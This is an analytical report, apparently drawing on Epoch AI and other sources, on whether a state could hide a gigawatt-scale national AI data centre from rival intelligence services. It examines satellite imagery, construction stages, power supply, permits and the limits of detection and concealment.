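# Could a Gigawatt-Scale National AI Project Be Hidden from Rival Intelligence Services?

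## What would have to be hidden, and from whom

A consolidated national AI project is a programme in which a state gathers a large part of its AI chips, electricity and engineers under its own direction, hoping to build more capable AI than its companies and laboratories could build separately. The chips would sit in a data centre, a group of buildings that houses computers and the equipment that powers and cools them. The largest AI data centres of 2026 have a capacity of about a gigawatt (a billion watts), enough power for a large city. Companies have built these in the open, but people who know the industry well disagree about whether a state could build and run one in secret while rival intelligence services were looking for it.

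Secrecy matters because of what a rival might do if it learned of the project. In Kreps, Brundage and colleagues' *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), Karl Mueller considers how a government might respond to a competitor closing in on artificial general intelligence, which he takes to be AI that outperforms people at a broad range of important tasks and can improve itself. The government might attack before the project was finished. Mueller's possible targets include data centres, chip factories, power plants and the researchers themselves, and his possible means include missiles, cyberattacks, quiet sabotage and assassination. Some strategists want to base a whole system of deterrence on the threat of sabotage. The government might instead let the competitor do the expensive early work and steal the results, a strategy Mueller thinks could suit China.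 It might also bargain over exchanges of technology or mutual openness, or it might race harder. Miles Brundage, in the same volume, considers racing harder dangerous in itself because competitors under pressure skimp on safety and security.

Mueller lists concealment as a defence against attack, along with hardened buildings, active defences and spare capacity. Unlike most of the others, concealment stops a builder from reassuring a rival by being open about the project. Leaders also act on their beliefs about a competitor's progress, right or wrong, and a government that finds partial evidence of a secret campus may well assume the worst.

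### Five separate secrets

The builder could try to hide five things from a rival: that the project exists, where it is, how large it is, what it is for, and how far it has progressed. A rival can learn one of these without the rest. An indiscreet official might reveal that the project exists without knowing where it is. A rival could also see the campus in satellite images but mistake it for a commercial cloud data centre.

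Epoch AI, a research organisation, keeps a public database of large AI data centres. Its working notes, *Methodology*, describe finding sites both by following a lead and by accident. Its researchers learned from a newspaper that Amazon had data centres in Madison County, Mississippi. They searched satellite images of the county and recognised the buildings because they resembled an Amazon site in Indiana. While looking for a Meta site in a business park in New Albany, Ohio, they came across an Amazon site and a Microsoft site.

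Once outsiders have found a site, they can estimate its size. Epoch AI works largely from the cooling equipment visible around the buildings, and estimates that its power figures are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time, so it would usually put a one-gigawatt site between 0.7 and 1.4 gigawatts. That is accurate enough to tell a national project from a university cluster, but not to detect that the builder had added a fifth more chips than planned.

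A site's purpose is harder to determine from outside. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, also writing in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, contrast AI with nuclear technology, which has its own specialized, observable infrastructure. Military and civilian AI are deeply intertwined and often functionally identical, so the same campus could serve a weapons laboratory or a chatbot and look the same from outside. Analysts can also mistake a civilian project for a strategic one. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) describes a scenario in which American analysts see China stockpiling advanced chips and conclude that it is surging ahead, when the chips are for a nationwide cloud computing service.

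Progress leaves the fewest traces, since much of it consists of software and ideas. The same essay cites the Chinese company DeepSeek, whose R1 model, released in January 2025, needed far less money and infrastructure than the leading American models. Senior officials from two US administrations said they were surprised. DeepSeek publishes its models, so a state project with strict secrecy should be even harder to follow.

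The most important of these secrets depends on what the builder fears. A rival planning a missile strike needs the site's coordinates, while a thief needs an insider or a way into the network and may never learn the address. A government deciding whether to race wants to know the project's size and progress, and one that hopes to bargain needs to know its purpose to understand what it is bargaining over. A builder that mainly fears bombing could therefore tolerate rumours about the programme if its location stayed secret, but one that fears setting off a race would have to hide the programme's existence.

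### The reference project

It is easier to judge whether a project can stay secret when its size is specified, so from here on this report uses one example. This "reference project" is a single AI campus with one gigawatt of IT power that a state builds and runs in secret.

IT power is the electricity the computers need at full capacity. Cooling, lighting and losses in the power supply add to this. Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is total facility power divided by IT power. Epoch AI assumes a PUE at peak load of 1.2 for the biggest cloud companies and 1.4 for everyone else, so the reference project would need a supply of 1.2 to 1.4 gigawatts. Data centres in Epoch AI's database typically consume 60–80% of their capacity on average, because of idle time and maintenance. At that rate, the reference project would draw roughly 0.7 to 1.1 gigawatts. The city of San Diego averages about 0.8 gigawatts,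 according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026).

In published figures, "one-gigawatt" often refers to a data centre's total facility power, as in Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025). Such a site holds between a sixth and almost a third less computing equipment than the reference project.

The number of chips follows from a formula in the notes of Epoch AI. Take the power of one chip, multiply it by 1.74 to allow for the rest of the server and the other computing equipment on site, and divide the result into the IT power. For a chip of Nvidia's Blackwell generation, at 1.2 kilowatts, this gives:

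1,000,000 kW ÷ (1.2 kW × 1.74) ≈ 480,000 chips

Chips differ greatly in speed, so analysts convert such counts into H100-equivalents (H100e), the number of Nvidia H100s (an earlier, widely used chip) with the same total peak performance. Epoch AI measures performance in 8-bit arithmetic, which it believes most of the largest training runs use. By that measure an H100 performs about 1.98 × 10¹⁵ operations per second and a Blackwell chip about 5 × 10¹⁵, so each Blackwell chip counts as roughly 2.5 H100e and the whole campus as roughly 1.2 million. The leading data centres of mid-2024 had about 100,000 H100e.

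The capital cost is about $38 billion under Epoch AI's cost model, of which $26 billion is for servers and networks and $12 billion is for land, buildings and utility works. The model describes commercial projects, most of them American. A state building covertly might pay less for labour but much more for anything it had to buy through intermediaries.

A builder would mostly have to hide the infrastructure around the chips and the people who build it, because the computers themselves take up little room. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* explains that Nvidia fits 72 Blackwell chips into a cabinet just over two metres tall that covers about half a square metre of floor. The reference project would need about 6,700 of these cabinets, which would cover less than half a football pitch if pushed together without aisles. By contrast, the campus of OpenAI's Stargate project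 in Abilene, Texas, occupies 3.5 square kilometres, even though its IT power is somewhat lower than the reference project's. About 3,000 people were working there in July 2025.

Real sites have now reached this scale. In September 2026 the largest operating AI data centre was SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, with an estimated 946 megawatts of IT power. New Carlisle in Indiana, which Amazon owns and the AI company Anthropic uses, overtook it on 19 October. According to that day's entry in Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates*, New Carlisle grew from 910 to 1,037 megawatts, at an estimated cost of $39.3 billion. It was built openly, and its power and cost are very close to those of the reference project.

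The sites differ more in computing capacity than in power. The figures below are Epoch AI estimates as of November 2026, with two exceptions. The first row comes from the arithmetic above, and the ratios in the last column are calculated from the other two columns.

| Site | IT power (MW) | Computing capacity (H100e) | H100e per MW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference project | 1,000 | about 1,200,000 | about 1,200 |
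| New Carlisle (Amazon's own chips) | 1,037 | 818,000 | 790 |
| Colossus 2 | 946 | 1,112,000 | 1,180 |
| Stargate Abilene (Nvidia chips) | 824 | 1,019,000 | 1,240 |
| Huawei Horinger, China (Huawei's own chips) | 170 | 81,000 | 480 |

A state cut off from the best chips would have more to hide for the same amount of computing. If it could obtain only chips like those at Horinger (last row), it would get less than half as much computing from the same gigawatt. It would need about 2.5 gigawatts and some 1.7 million chips to match the reference project's 1.2 million H100e.

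The project also need not occupy a single campus. Epoch AI expected in late 2025 that companies would keep training their largest models in single data centres for about two more years, partly because networks between distant sites add points of failure. A state that wanted secrecy might accept that drawback and spread its chips among many smaller buildings. It would then have more sites to hide, each of them smaller, with data traffic running between them.

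### Who is looking

State intelligence services have their own imaging satellites, intercept communications, break into networks and recruit agents. Open-source analysts, such as those at Epoch AI, use only information that is public or for sale, including satellite images, building and air-quality permits, company statements and news reports.

Some detection methods depend on the target's consent. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) sorts methods by what an observer needs to use them. Satellites need no cooperation from the state they observe. Drones and aircraft need access to its airspace, and obtaining electricity records requires help from its utilities. A hostile builder would refuse both, so a rival service would have to rely on satellites, intercepts, agents, defectors and any records it could steal.

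How well intelligence services can detect such sites is largely secret, so published work gives only a minimum estimate of their ability. If a small research group can identify a cooling plant in a commercial image, a major intelligence service can too, and can probably do a great deal more. Koopmanschap and Barten note that open research like theirs can show that detection is possible at some scale, but not how small a site an agency could find. They judge that sites with no special concealment remain mostly detectable down to about 10,000 H100e. If the builder actively hides the site, they cannot rule out secret sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100e, although they call hiding 100,000 "difficult". The reference project is twelve times larger than the top of that range. Koopmanschap and Barten also attach large uncertainty to everything they say about active concealment, which is the case that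 matters here.

The public record is also a poor guide to the odds of finding a site whose owner wants it hidden. Epoch AI estimates that its database covered 46% of the world's AI computing capacity on 3 December 2026, with a 90% confidence interval from 30% to 79%. That figure could overstate the odds, because the owners of those sites were seldom trying to hide them. The researchers usually start from an announcement, a news story or a tip on social media and then turn to satellite pictures, and a secret state project would offer them no announcement and no permit. The figure could also understate the odds, because the database leaves out most data centres that opened before 2024 and gives priority to large ones, so the missing capacity is not all in sites that researchers looked for and failed to find.

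### The disagreement

Dylan Patel, who runs the chip-research firm SemiAnalysis, said in an October 2024 podcast interview that China has so much new industry that a gigawatt there is "like a drop in the bucket" and "it would be very easy to hide it", for instance inside a converted aluminium smelter. National electricity figures give his claim some support. Epoch AI estimates that 30 gigawatts would be about 2.5% of China's generation, so one gigawatt would be less than 0.1%. In Britain, one gigawatt would be about 3%.

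Epoch AI, however, argues that the cooling equipment of such a site is too large to miss from orbit. It therefore calls the popular comparison with the Manhattan Project, the secret American programme that built the first atomic bombs, "somewhat inapt".

A further worry, raised in the AI Frontiers essay, is that rivals will see the buildings but misjudge what goes on inside them. Vaynman and Volpe's argument about military and civilian AI leads to a similar concern. Patel and Epoch AI disagree about whether a project's existence and location can be hidden, but whichever is right, rivals who found the site could still misjudge its purpose and progress.

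## Construction seen from orbit

The disagreement between Patel and Epoch AI starts with construction. Before the reference project could run any chips, its builder would have to clear land and put up very large buildings in the open. For the American sites that Epoch AI was tracking in November 2025, the time from the start of construction to a gigawatt of total facility power ranged from 1 to 3.6 years. A rival with imaging satellites would photograph the site many times in that period, but might not notice the project because the pictures would also show many other building sites.

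### What the pictures show

The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* describes how construction looks in electro-optical satellite imagery, which records reflected sunlight and looks much like photographs. The sequence starts with site clearing and the planning of the data halls (the buildings that hold the computers), followed by foundations, steel frame, roof and cladding. Cooling equipment and substations, which step down high-voltage grid power for use on site, come next. During commissioning, the last stage, the operator tests the equipment and brings the computers into service.

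How much of this an analyst can follow depends on an image's resolution, the length on the ground of one side of a pixel.

| Resolution | Source | What an analyst can make out |
|---|---|---|
| 10 m | Sentinel-2, a European satellite programme; free | Cleared land, site boundaries, large buildings and their roofs |
| About 50 cm | Commercial satellites | Substations, rows of generators, cooling towers |
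| 30 cm or better | The sharpest commercial satellites, and aircraft | The small fans on individual cooling units |

The Stargate campus in Abilene covers about 35,000 Sentinel-2 pixels, so anyone comparing images from before and after construction would see the change. Individual machines are too small to make out at that resolution. The cooling towers at Google's data centre in Omaha, which shed heat by evaporating water, have fans 5.5 metres in diameter, according to Epoch AI. Each fan would fill about a quarter of a Sentinel-2 pixel, but would be 18 pixels wide in an image with 30-centimetre pixels. Air-cooled chillers, which shed heat without evaporating water, have much smaller fans that show up only in the sharpest images.

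Clearing shows first, and software can measure it. Leaves absorb red light and strongly reflect near-infrared light, so analysts calculate a vegetation index (NDVI) for each pixel:

NDVI = (near-infrared − red) ÷ (near-infrared + red)

The vegetation index drops when bulldozers strip a field. Janosov applies it to Sentinel-2 images in *Quantifying Vegetation Loss Around the Largest U.S. Data Centers*, controlling for the season so that winter browning is not mistaken for clearing. A desert has little vegetation to lose, so an analyst has to look for roads, fences and disturbed soil instead.

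The Chinese company VNET's campus in Inner Mongolia shows the sequence of construction. According to Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab*, clearing began in late March 2024. By February 2025 five buildings were going up, and the chillers were in place although no building had a complete roof. The first building was structurally complete in April 2025. By December four buildings were running, with an estimated 221 megawatts of IT power in total. Epoch AI lists only four high-resolution images of the campus, so reconstructing this history did not require constant surveillance.

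Epoch AI inferred when the buildings started running. It cannot see computers through a finished roof, so it allows three months for fitting out after a building is structurally complete. Occasionally the evidence is more direct. Epoch AI's *CoreWeave Chester VA*, on a site in Virginia, judged one building operational from coloured traces on its cooling-tower fans. A satellite camera can record different colours at slightly different moments, so a fan blade leaves a coloured trace only if it is spinning.

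Buildings on a large campus are at different stages of construction at the same time, which helps the observer. An image in Epoch AI's *Fluidstack Lake Mariner* shows three apparently finished buildings, a fourth with 17 cooling units on its roof while its shell was still going up, and a fifth that was only an outline at the foundation. An analyst who has identified the first building on such a site can make a good guess about the rest. The Federation of American Scientists says that pictures of bare foundations might also reveal how many rows of computer cabinets a hall will hold, which can't be seen once the roof is on.

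### Telling a data centre from a warehouse

For much of its construction, a data hall looks like any other big shed with a flat, pale roof. Epoch AI relies on three features that together set a modern AI data centre apart from warehouses and factories:

- **Cooling equipment** stands around the buildings or on their roofs, usually as rectangular units with fans on top.
- **Backup generators**, usually diesel, stand in a row along the side of the building, sometimes with visible exhaust stacks.
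- **A substation** lies close by. In the United States it usually looks like a grey slab with boxes and cables on it. In China a rectangular building often covers it, but cables still come out.

A factory can have a substation and an office block can have chillers, so a combination of such features is better evidence of a data center than any one alone. According to the Federation of American Scientists, a large building with only trucks and loading areas visible around its edge is probably a warehouse.

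A builder could leave some of these features out. Epoch AI finds that the largest AI data centres increasingly have backup generators that supply much less than their peak power, and a state that could tolerate power cuts might install none. Cooling is harder to omit, although Amazon's standard data centre has no obvious fans outside and can house tens of thousands of its own Trainium chips. Epoch AI expects that design to become less practical as computers pack more power into the same space. The reference project would also need a whole row of such buildings, because it has about 480,000 chips that each use more power than a Trainium. The row would be conspicuous for its size and electricity supply, even if each building looked harmless.

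### Where the leads come from

Most of Epoch AI's finds begin with written sources, including news, announcements, other organisations' databases and its own earlier work on computing clusters. In the Madison County search, its researchers zoomed in on a big patch of freshly cleared land that they saw in satellite images.

The newspaper report that prompted the search helped most, because it narrowed the area to one county. Madison County covers about 1,900 square kilometres, while China covers about 9.6 million, roughly 5,000 times as much. The researchers also knew what Amazon's buildings look like, whereas a secret state project might not resemble anything in their files. When an image search fails, they use AI tools to look for documents, which often give a more precise address. Building, water and air-quality permits are especially useful, since American developers need them and many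 local governments publish them online.

The database has grown quickly with these methods. At its launch in November 2025 it held 13 American sites with about 15% of the world's AI computing capacity, a figure that 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* also reports. It now holds 96 sites in several countries, with an estimated 46% of world capacity. A small team can evidently find many sites in a year when owners leave a trail of documents. Epoch AI acknowledges that its method misses some sites because no news report, rumour or database mentions them.

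Even in the United States, some data center owners conceal their involvement. *How we identified 500+ planned data centers*, a newsletter from Cleanview, which sells data on such projects, describes developers who work for as long as possible through opaque holding companies, such as Wildcat LLC for Meta. This hides the customer, but researchers can still investigate the named company and the construction site. A state building in secret could exempt itself from public permits and punish a newspaper that wrote about the site.

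Permits matter less once analysts have a location. Epoch AI's *Alibaba Zhangbei* reconstructs the history of a large Chinese site from satellite images, a model of its cooling equipment and assumptions about its chips. The history of the Ulanqab campus rests on similar evidence. But neither owner was hiding its site. At Ulanqab, VNET announced its agreement with the city government in the same month that clearing began. These sites are good evidence that outsiders can follow construction in China without official help, but much weaker evidence that they could find a project nobody had mentioned.

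### Checking a builder's claims at Ajman

The Federation of American Scientists tested satellite pictures against a builder's statements about a site in Ajman, United Arab Emirates. Khazna Data Centers announced a 100-megawatt data centre there in October 2024 and said it had broken ground by the 15th. A Sentinel-2 picture from 14 October supports this, showing the outline of the site and a dark line inside it. A sharper picture a month later showed that the line was the start of a paved road.

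The pictures give less support to the next claim. In a press release on 21 April 2025, Khazna said that the "steel structures" were complete, but a picture taken on 3 April shows unfinished foundations and bare ground at the eastern end. That picture is not conclusive by itself because it was taken 18 days before the press release, but the metal framework was still only nearing completion in late August. The Federation of American Scientists acknowledges that Khazna may have meant something else by the phrase. In October 2024 Khazna had also promised a working data centre by the third quarter of 2025, but in April 2025 it gave December 2026 as the date for the first phase, which fits the pictures much better.

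A builder therefore cannot easily exaggerate or play down its progress to a rival that has found the site. An earlier picture of Ajman is more relevant to secrecy. It was taken on 3 May 2024, five months before the announcement, and shows two fenced yards with vehicles and building materials. Anyone could have looked at the yards, but nothing distinguished them from the start of a factory or a shopping centre. The analysts understood them because they already knew what Khazna later built there.

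### Searching without a lead

The Federation of American Scientists concludes that optical imagery is "not well suited" to finding data centres without prior leads. Recent high-resolution images are expensive for independent researchers, the buildings may be too generic to recognise, and a finished site changes little from month to month. The Federation considers automated detection mostly a future possibility, because a program would need many training images and would have to distinguish data centres from other industrial plants.

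The researcher Joshua Clymer has built a program of this kind, an image classifier that judges whether a satellite picture contains a data centre. Koopmanschap and Barten report that it recognised every site above 10 megawatts in its small test sample but missed all four smaller ones, which had capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 megawatts. On this evidence, a program should easily recognise the reference project, at a hundred times the 10-megawatt threshold, when shown a picture of it.

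A search also depends on how often the program raises a false alarm, by labelling an ordinary building a data centre. Koopmanschap and Barten give no false-alarm rate for Clymer's classifier, and without one its perfect score on large sites says little about how it would perform across a whole country. Suppose that a country has a million large buildings, that one of them belongs to a secret AI project, and that the program wrongly flags only 0.1% of the others:

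1,000,000 × 0.001 = 1,000 false alarms

Even if the program never missed a real site, each building on the list would have only about a one in a thousand chance of being the right one. With a false-alarm rate of 1%, the list would grow to 10,000 buildings.

Rates as low as 0.1% may be hard to reach with free images. *Infra-Bench CLS* (Guthrie, Oughton and colleagues, 2026) tested how well seven image-recognition models could sort facilities into types such as airports, power plants and data centres. It used 18,756 sets of Sentinel images, each covering a 600-metre square around a known facility, and scored the models by F1, which combines the share of a model's positive answers that are right with the share of real examples it finds. The best model scored 77.6% on data centres. If the two shares were equal, more than a fifth of the sites it labelled data centres would be something else, and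 it would miss more than a fifth of the real ones. No model scored above 39% on either transmission or distribution substations, partly because the two look almost identical at 10-metre resolution and partly because many labels in the underlying map were unreliable.

A national search would be harder than this test because every picture in the test had a facility at its centre, while most of a country is fields, forest and ordinary buildings. But a searcher looking for a gigawatt campus could ignore everything small, which would make the task easier. Cooling equipment alone would not narrow the list enough. Koopmanschap and Barten cite American survey data in which 43% of commercial buildings larger than about 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower. A searcher would have to consider the amount of equipment, as well as the generators and the substation.

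An intelligence service could check a list of 1,000 suspected sites, though the same list would overwhelm a small research group. The Federation of American Scientists puts the price of a recent high-resolution image at hundreds to several thousand dollars, so one image of every site would cost between a few hundred thousand dollars and several million. If each image took an hour to analyse, one person could finish in about six months. A state could even afford to photograph all of China. At $15 per square kilometre, the lowest commercial price the Federation gives, one complete set of images would cost about $144 million, or 0.4% of the reference project's capital cost. The cheapest images are unlikely to be the sharpest, but major powers also have their own satellites.

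An intelligence service could shorten the list further by using coarse, frequent images to find large areas of newly cleared land, discarding those that became housing or farmland, and taking sharp images of the rest. The Federation of American Scientists' objections about cost and access apply mainly to researchers who must buy their images. Its point that the buildings look generic applies to everyone and lends some support to Patel's argument, because the more new industry a country builds, the more suspect sites will remain after a close look. Koopmanschap and Barten therefore treat satellite images as a first filter, with other kinds of evidence to confirm the findings.

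### Hiding the work while it goes on

Cloud gives the builder some cover. The Federation of American Scientists considers it a serious obstacle to optical imagery over rainy regions. Radar satellites can see through cloud and at night because they make pictures with their own pulses, but their images are less useful for identifying what a building is for. In tests by Guthrie and colleagues, a model that used only radar images averaged 36% across ten types of facility, against 56% for one that used optical images. Some of that gap may come from the researchers preparing the radar data differently from how it was prepared for the model's original training. A rival could still use radar to notice a large new structure, then wait for a clear day to identify it. Since a campus takes a year or more to build, the rival would rarely have to wait too long.

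A builder that does not tunnel can put up a roof early and do the remaining work beneath it. Meta already houses part of its Prometheus data centre in Ohio in weatherproof tents, according to 404 Media, so large temporary covers are practical. A cover would hide the foundations, the layout of the cabinets and the delivery of the computers, but not the cleared land or its own size. Equipment that sheds heat into the air also cannot work in a sealed shed. Changing the order of work might be more useful. At Ulanqab the chillers were visible before the roofs were finished, which gave observers months to recognise the site. Installing the cooling last would deny a rival that early clue but would probably slow the project.

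Paint, netting and patterned surfaces might also help hide a campus from AI systems that analyse satellite images. *The emerging AI battlespace* (Jingjie He, 2026) discusses threats to these systems and cites research on "adversarial patches", patterns that cause a detection program to overlook an object. Such a pattern has to exploit the weaknesses of a particular kind of program, and the builder would not know which programs a rival service used. A pattern that fooled the software could also look very odd to a human analyst. A campus of several square kilometres has far more to disguise than an aircraft or a truck, and netting over the cooling equipment would obstruct its airflow.

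Some activities are brief enough to schedule between satellite passes. Workers could unload trucks or move distinctive machinery when nothing was overhead, and an operator might pause its computers and stop the fans for a few minutes to avoid the coloured traces seen in Virginia. Construction takes too long to fit between passes. At Ulanqab the first five buildings took about a year each from clearing to operation, and Epoch AI expects each of the next four to take about two years. Timing even the brief activities would require the builder to track a growing number of foreign military and commercial satellites.

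An American project would face the same exposure. In June 2026 the Chinese company Changguang Satellite published detailed pictures of Nvidia's and Apple's headquarters in California, taken by its Jilin-1 satellites. The company called the release "routine satellite news" and said that Jilin-1 images were publicly available (Zhang, 2026, *Chinese satellite company releases images of Nvidia, Apple HQs*).

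## Electricity supply and grid connections

A rival could also search by electricity use. Instead of checking every large building in a country, it could look for sites that receive or generate the 1.2 to 1.4 gigawatts that the reference project would need. Few sites of any kind use that much. The project would need all of this power at one site, whereas Patel's "drop in the bucket" compares a gigawatt with China's whole supply.

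### One gigawatt in proportion

Generating capacity is the most electricity a country's power stations can produce at one time. American capacity reached 1,297 gigawatts in April 2026, according to the US Energy Information Administration's *Monthly Energy Review* (2026). China had 4,160 gigawatts at the end of October 2026, according to official figures in Yicai's *国家能源局：截至10月底全国累计发电装机容量41.6亿千瓦 同比增长10.9%* (2026). One gigawatt is about 0.08% of the American total and 0.02% of the Chinese total.

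China's capacity grew by about 410 gigawatts in twelve months, or more than a gigawatt a day, from the 3,750 gigawatts reported in China Daily's *China's installed power capacity up 17.3% by October end* (2025). The United States added 53 gigawatts in 2025, according to the EIA's *New U.S. electric generating capacity expected to reach a record high* (2026). About 310 of China's 410 gigawatts were wind and solar, which alone cannot run a campus through a still night. The other 100 gigawatts could still supply a new reference project every four or five days. Chinese authorities also round the national total to the nearest 10 gigawatts, so a new one-gigawatt power station might not change it.

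Installed capacity overstates a country's electricity supply because few power stations run at full output all year. From January to October 2026, China's power stations generated as much electricity as they would have in 2,406 hours at full output, about a third of the hours in that period. Average output is therefore a fairer figure to compare with the demand of a campus that runs day and night.

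| Country | Average power (GW) | One gigawatt as a share |
|---|---|---|
| China, January to October 2026 | about 1,300 | 0.08% |
| United States, 2025 | 506 | 0.2% |
| France, 2024 | about 60 | 1.7% |
| United Kingdom, 2025 | 37 | 2.7% |

The Chinese figure follows from the capacity and running hours above. The American one is annual generation from the EIA's *Electricity generation, capacity, and sales in the United States*, averaged over the year, and the British one is annual demand reported by Enerdata. The French one comes from Epoch AI's estimate that 30 gigawatts would be about half of France's power.

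On these numbers, Patel is right about China and nearly as right about the United States. Nobody could find the project by looking for a rise in either country's national electricity statistics. In Britain or France, grid planners would have to make room for it years ahead, and many people would have to know that something very large was coming.

### From power station to chip

To connect a campus to the public grid, the customer first tells a utility how much power it wants and where, and the utility studies whether its lines and power stations can cope. In the United States, much of this information becomes public. Epoch AI uses announcements of new demand from MISO, which runs the grid across much of the central United States, and many of these concern large data centres. According to Cleanview's *Colossus 1 & 2*, Memphis's city utility disclosed in May 2025 that it was studying a supply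 of between 260 megawatts and 1.1 gigawatts for Colossus 2, before the developer, xAI (now SpaceXAI), had submitted a final request. A state could send its request through a ministry and publish nothing, but its grid engineers would still have to know the size and location of the load, though not its purpose.

Next come the power lines. For a given amount of power, a higher voltage means a proportionally lower current, and the heat lost in a wire depends on the square of the current:

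heat lost = current² × resistance

For a given amount of power, raising the voltage tenfold cuts the loss in the line to a hundredth, so a gigawatt travels at high voltage, on tall towers that often stand in a long strip of cleared land. An analyst can follow the strip in either direction between the customer and a power station or existing trunk line.

The lines end in a substation at the campus. Its largest transformers, which change the voltage, weigh hundreds of tonnes and arrive by rail or on special trailers. The Federation of American Scientists explains how to tell a substation from a switchyard, which only reroutes power and usually has no transformers. Some operators put the whole substation indoors to reduce noise or, in hot and dry countries such as the United Arab Emirates, to control its temperature. Short cables to the data halls can run underground, but the high-voltage lines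 that end at the building still reveal the substation.

Very little is visible from outside once the power enters the data halls, where cables carry it to cabinets that each draw more than 100 kilowatts, about ten times as much as a cabinet in an ordinary data centre. An outside rival could learn how much power the campus could take, but not how the builder had divided it among the computers.

### Records a state can withhold

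American developers need air-quality permits for backup diesel generators and gas turbines, and these permits list at least the number of generators and the capacity of each. For example, the plans for one of the data centres Amazon built for Anthropic include 238 emergency diesel generators. Epoch AI finds that applications for turbines often give more detail, including blueprints, the address, the owner and the number of buildings planned. The EIA's *Preliminary Monthly Electric Generator Inventory* (2026) covers existing and proposed generators at every American power plant of one megawatt or more. Company filings can also disclose equipment purchases, such as SpaceX's agreement to buy about $2 billion worth of mobile gas turbines and related equipment.

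These records are most useful in combination. For the Stargate campus in Abilene, Epoch AI had six separate estimates of power per building, ranging from 139 to 190 megawatts. Some came from direct reports and others from its models of cooling equipment and chips. Epoch AI settled on 147 megawatts.

An authoritarian state could withhold all of these documents. A rival's biggest loss would be early warning, because permits describe buildings before they exist. Epoch AI acknowledges that without permits it has a less clear picture of what a site will become. Once the equipment is in place, official documents can even be misleading.

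### The turbines and substations of Colossus

xAI's first Colossus data centre, in a former Electrolux factory in Memphis, had permits for 15 temporary gas turbines, according to the Federation of American Scientists. The Southern Environmental Law Center, a campaign group, had a plane fly over the site in spring 2025, and the photographs showed 35. Gas turbines are fairly easy to count from above because they stand in rows facing the same way, each with a round exhaust stack and a square air filter. After public complaints, xAI began to remove the extra turbines. In July 2025 it won approval for 15 permanent turbines, and a satellite picture from October showed 12.

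That October picture also showed a substation southeast of the main building. The analysts estimated its capacity at about 150 megawatts because it was about the same size as a substation to the northwest. The Memphis utility had marked the northwestern one on a satellite image in 2024 and given its planned capacity as 150 megawatts. The estimate was also consistent with the utility's plans for the southeastern substation.

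This was an easy test of the method, because a similar yard next door had a published rating and the utility had announced in May that it was building a substation to supply xAI with another 150 megawatts. Even the northwestern yard turned out to deliver 142 megawatts, not 150. A rival looking at an unfamiliar design in another country should expect a much larger error, although it would hardly confuse a small factory's substation with one built to supply a gigawatt.

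Anyone who judged Colossus 2 by the connections on its own site would have concluded that it could not run. In a picture from August 2025, SemiAnalysis counted 119 air-cooled chillers, enough to cool roughly 200 megawatts of equipment, but found neither a substation nor turbines on the site. The turbines were across the state border in Mississippi, where xAI may have expected faster approval, according to Epoch AI's *Colossus 2*. They stood on the grounds of an old power station in Southaven, and medium-voltage lines carried their output to the data halls. In mid-2026 the data centre still had no public grid supply and only a small gas line of its own.

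A secret builder could copy this arrangement so that an analyst who found only the power station might take it for an ordinary one, and an analyst who found only the halls might take them for warehouses. But the lines between them would reveal the connection, and the power station in this case was easy to spot. By mid-May 2026 Cleanview could count about 59 turbines there in satellite images, with a combined capacity of roughly 1.3 gigawatts.

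The written record for Southaven was much worse. Groups that sued xAI in April 2026 believed that the site had 33 turbines, and the state regulator then said that it had 46. Some of the 59 had probably arrived after that. Mississippi had issued an air permit in March for 41 permanent generators totalling about 1.2 gigawatts, but xAI had not installed any of them. Some of the machines on site were on trailers, and the regulator considers such units exempt from permits for up to a year, which the Southern Environmental Law Center disputes. A researcher who had only the permit would have come close to the site's total capacity, but only by luck, because the permit covered none of the machines there.

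### What a meter would show

A data centre draws nearly the same amount of electricity day and night, while homes and offices use more at some hours than at others. A rival with access to electricity records could therefore look for large, flat loads. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that many other customers have similar loads. Aluminium smelters, chip factories, paper mills and chemical plants all run continuously, as do cryptocurrency mines, of which American officials have identified 137 with a combined capacity of about 10.3 gigawatts. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that the size of a load cannot show that it belongs to an AI data centre.

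They mainly discuss loads of 10 megawatts or less, where lookalikes are most numerous. The largest of those cryptocurrency mines draws up to 500 megawatts, less than half of what the reference project would need. A rival looking for a gigawatt load would have a short list of candidate sites, mostly heavy industry and known data centres, which is part of the appeal of Patel's converted smelter.

Very fast measurements of power use might narrow the list further. The chips in a large training run work in step, so their power use can dip together when they pause to exchange results or save progress. A smelter's power use shouldn't show this pattern. But batteries can smooth out the dips, and large AI sites already have them. Cleanview counted 119 big battery units at the first Colossus, with a capacity of roughly 120 megawatts.

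Getting the measurements without the utilities' help is the harder problem. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) describes doing this either by stealing data that the grid already collects or by placing devices that measure activity on the grid. An intelligence service that broke into the grid's control system could search a whole region at once. Sensors that pick up vibration, noise or electromagnetic emissions have to be close to the suspected site, so Koopmanschap and Barten regard them as a way to confirm a suspicion rather than to search.

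Even a perfect power reading would leave the amount of computing uncertain. If a rival measured a peak of 1.3 gigawatts at the substation, a PUE of 1.2 to 1.4 would imply IT power of between 0.93 and 1.08 gigawatts. That could mean as few as 450,000 H100e with Huawei chips like those at Horinger, or as many as 1.3 million with Nvidia's Blackwell chips. The rival would need to know which chips the builder had to narrow this range much.

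### Going off the grid

Koopmanschap and Barten consider power monitoring "relatively straightforward" to evade at any scale, because the builder can generate its own electricity. Colossus 2 shows that this is practical at about a gigawatt. Generating power on site also saves time. Utilities had told xAI that a grid connection for its first site would take years, but with mobile generators the company was running computers there within four months of the first generator's arrival. A rival that relied on watching grid requests would have no request to find and much less time to detect the site before it began operating.

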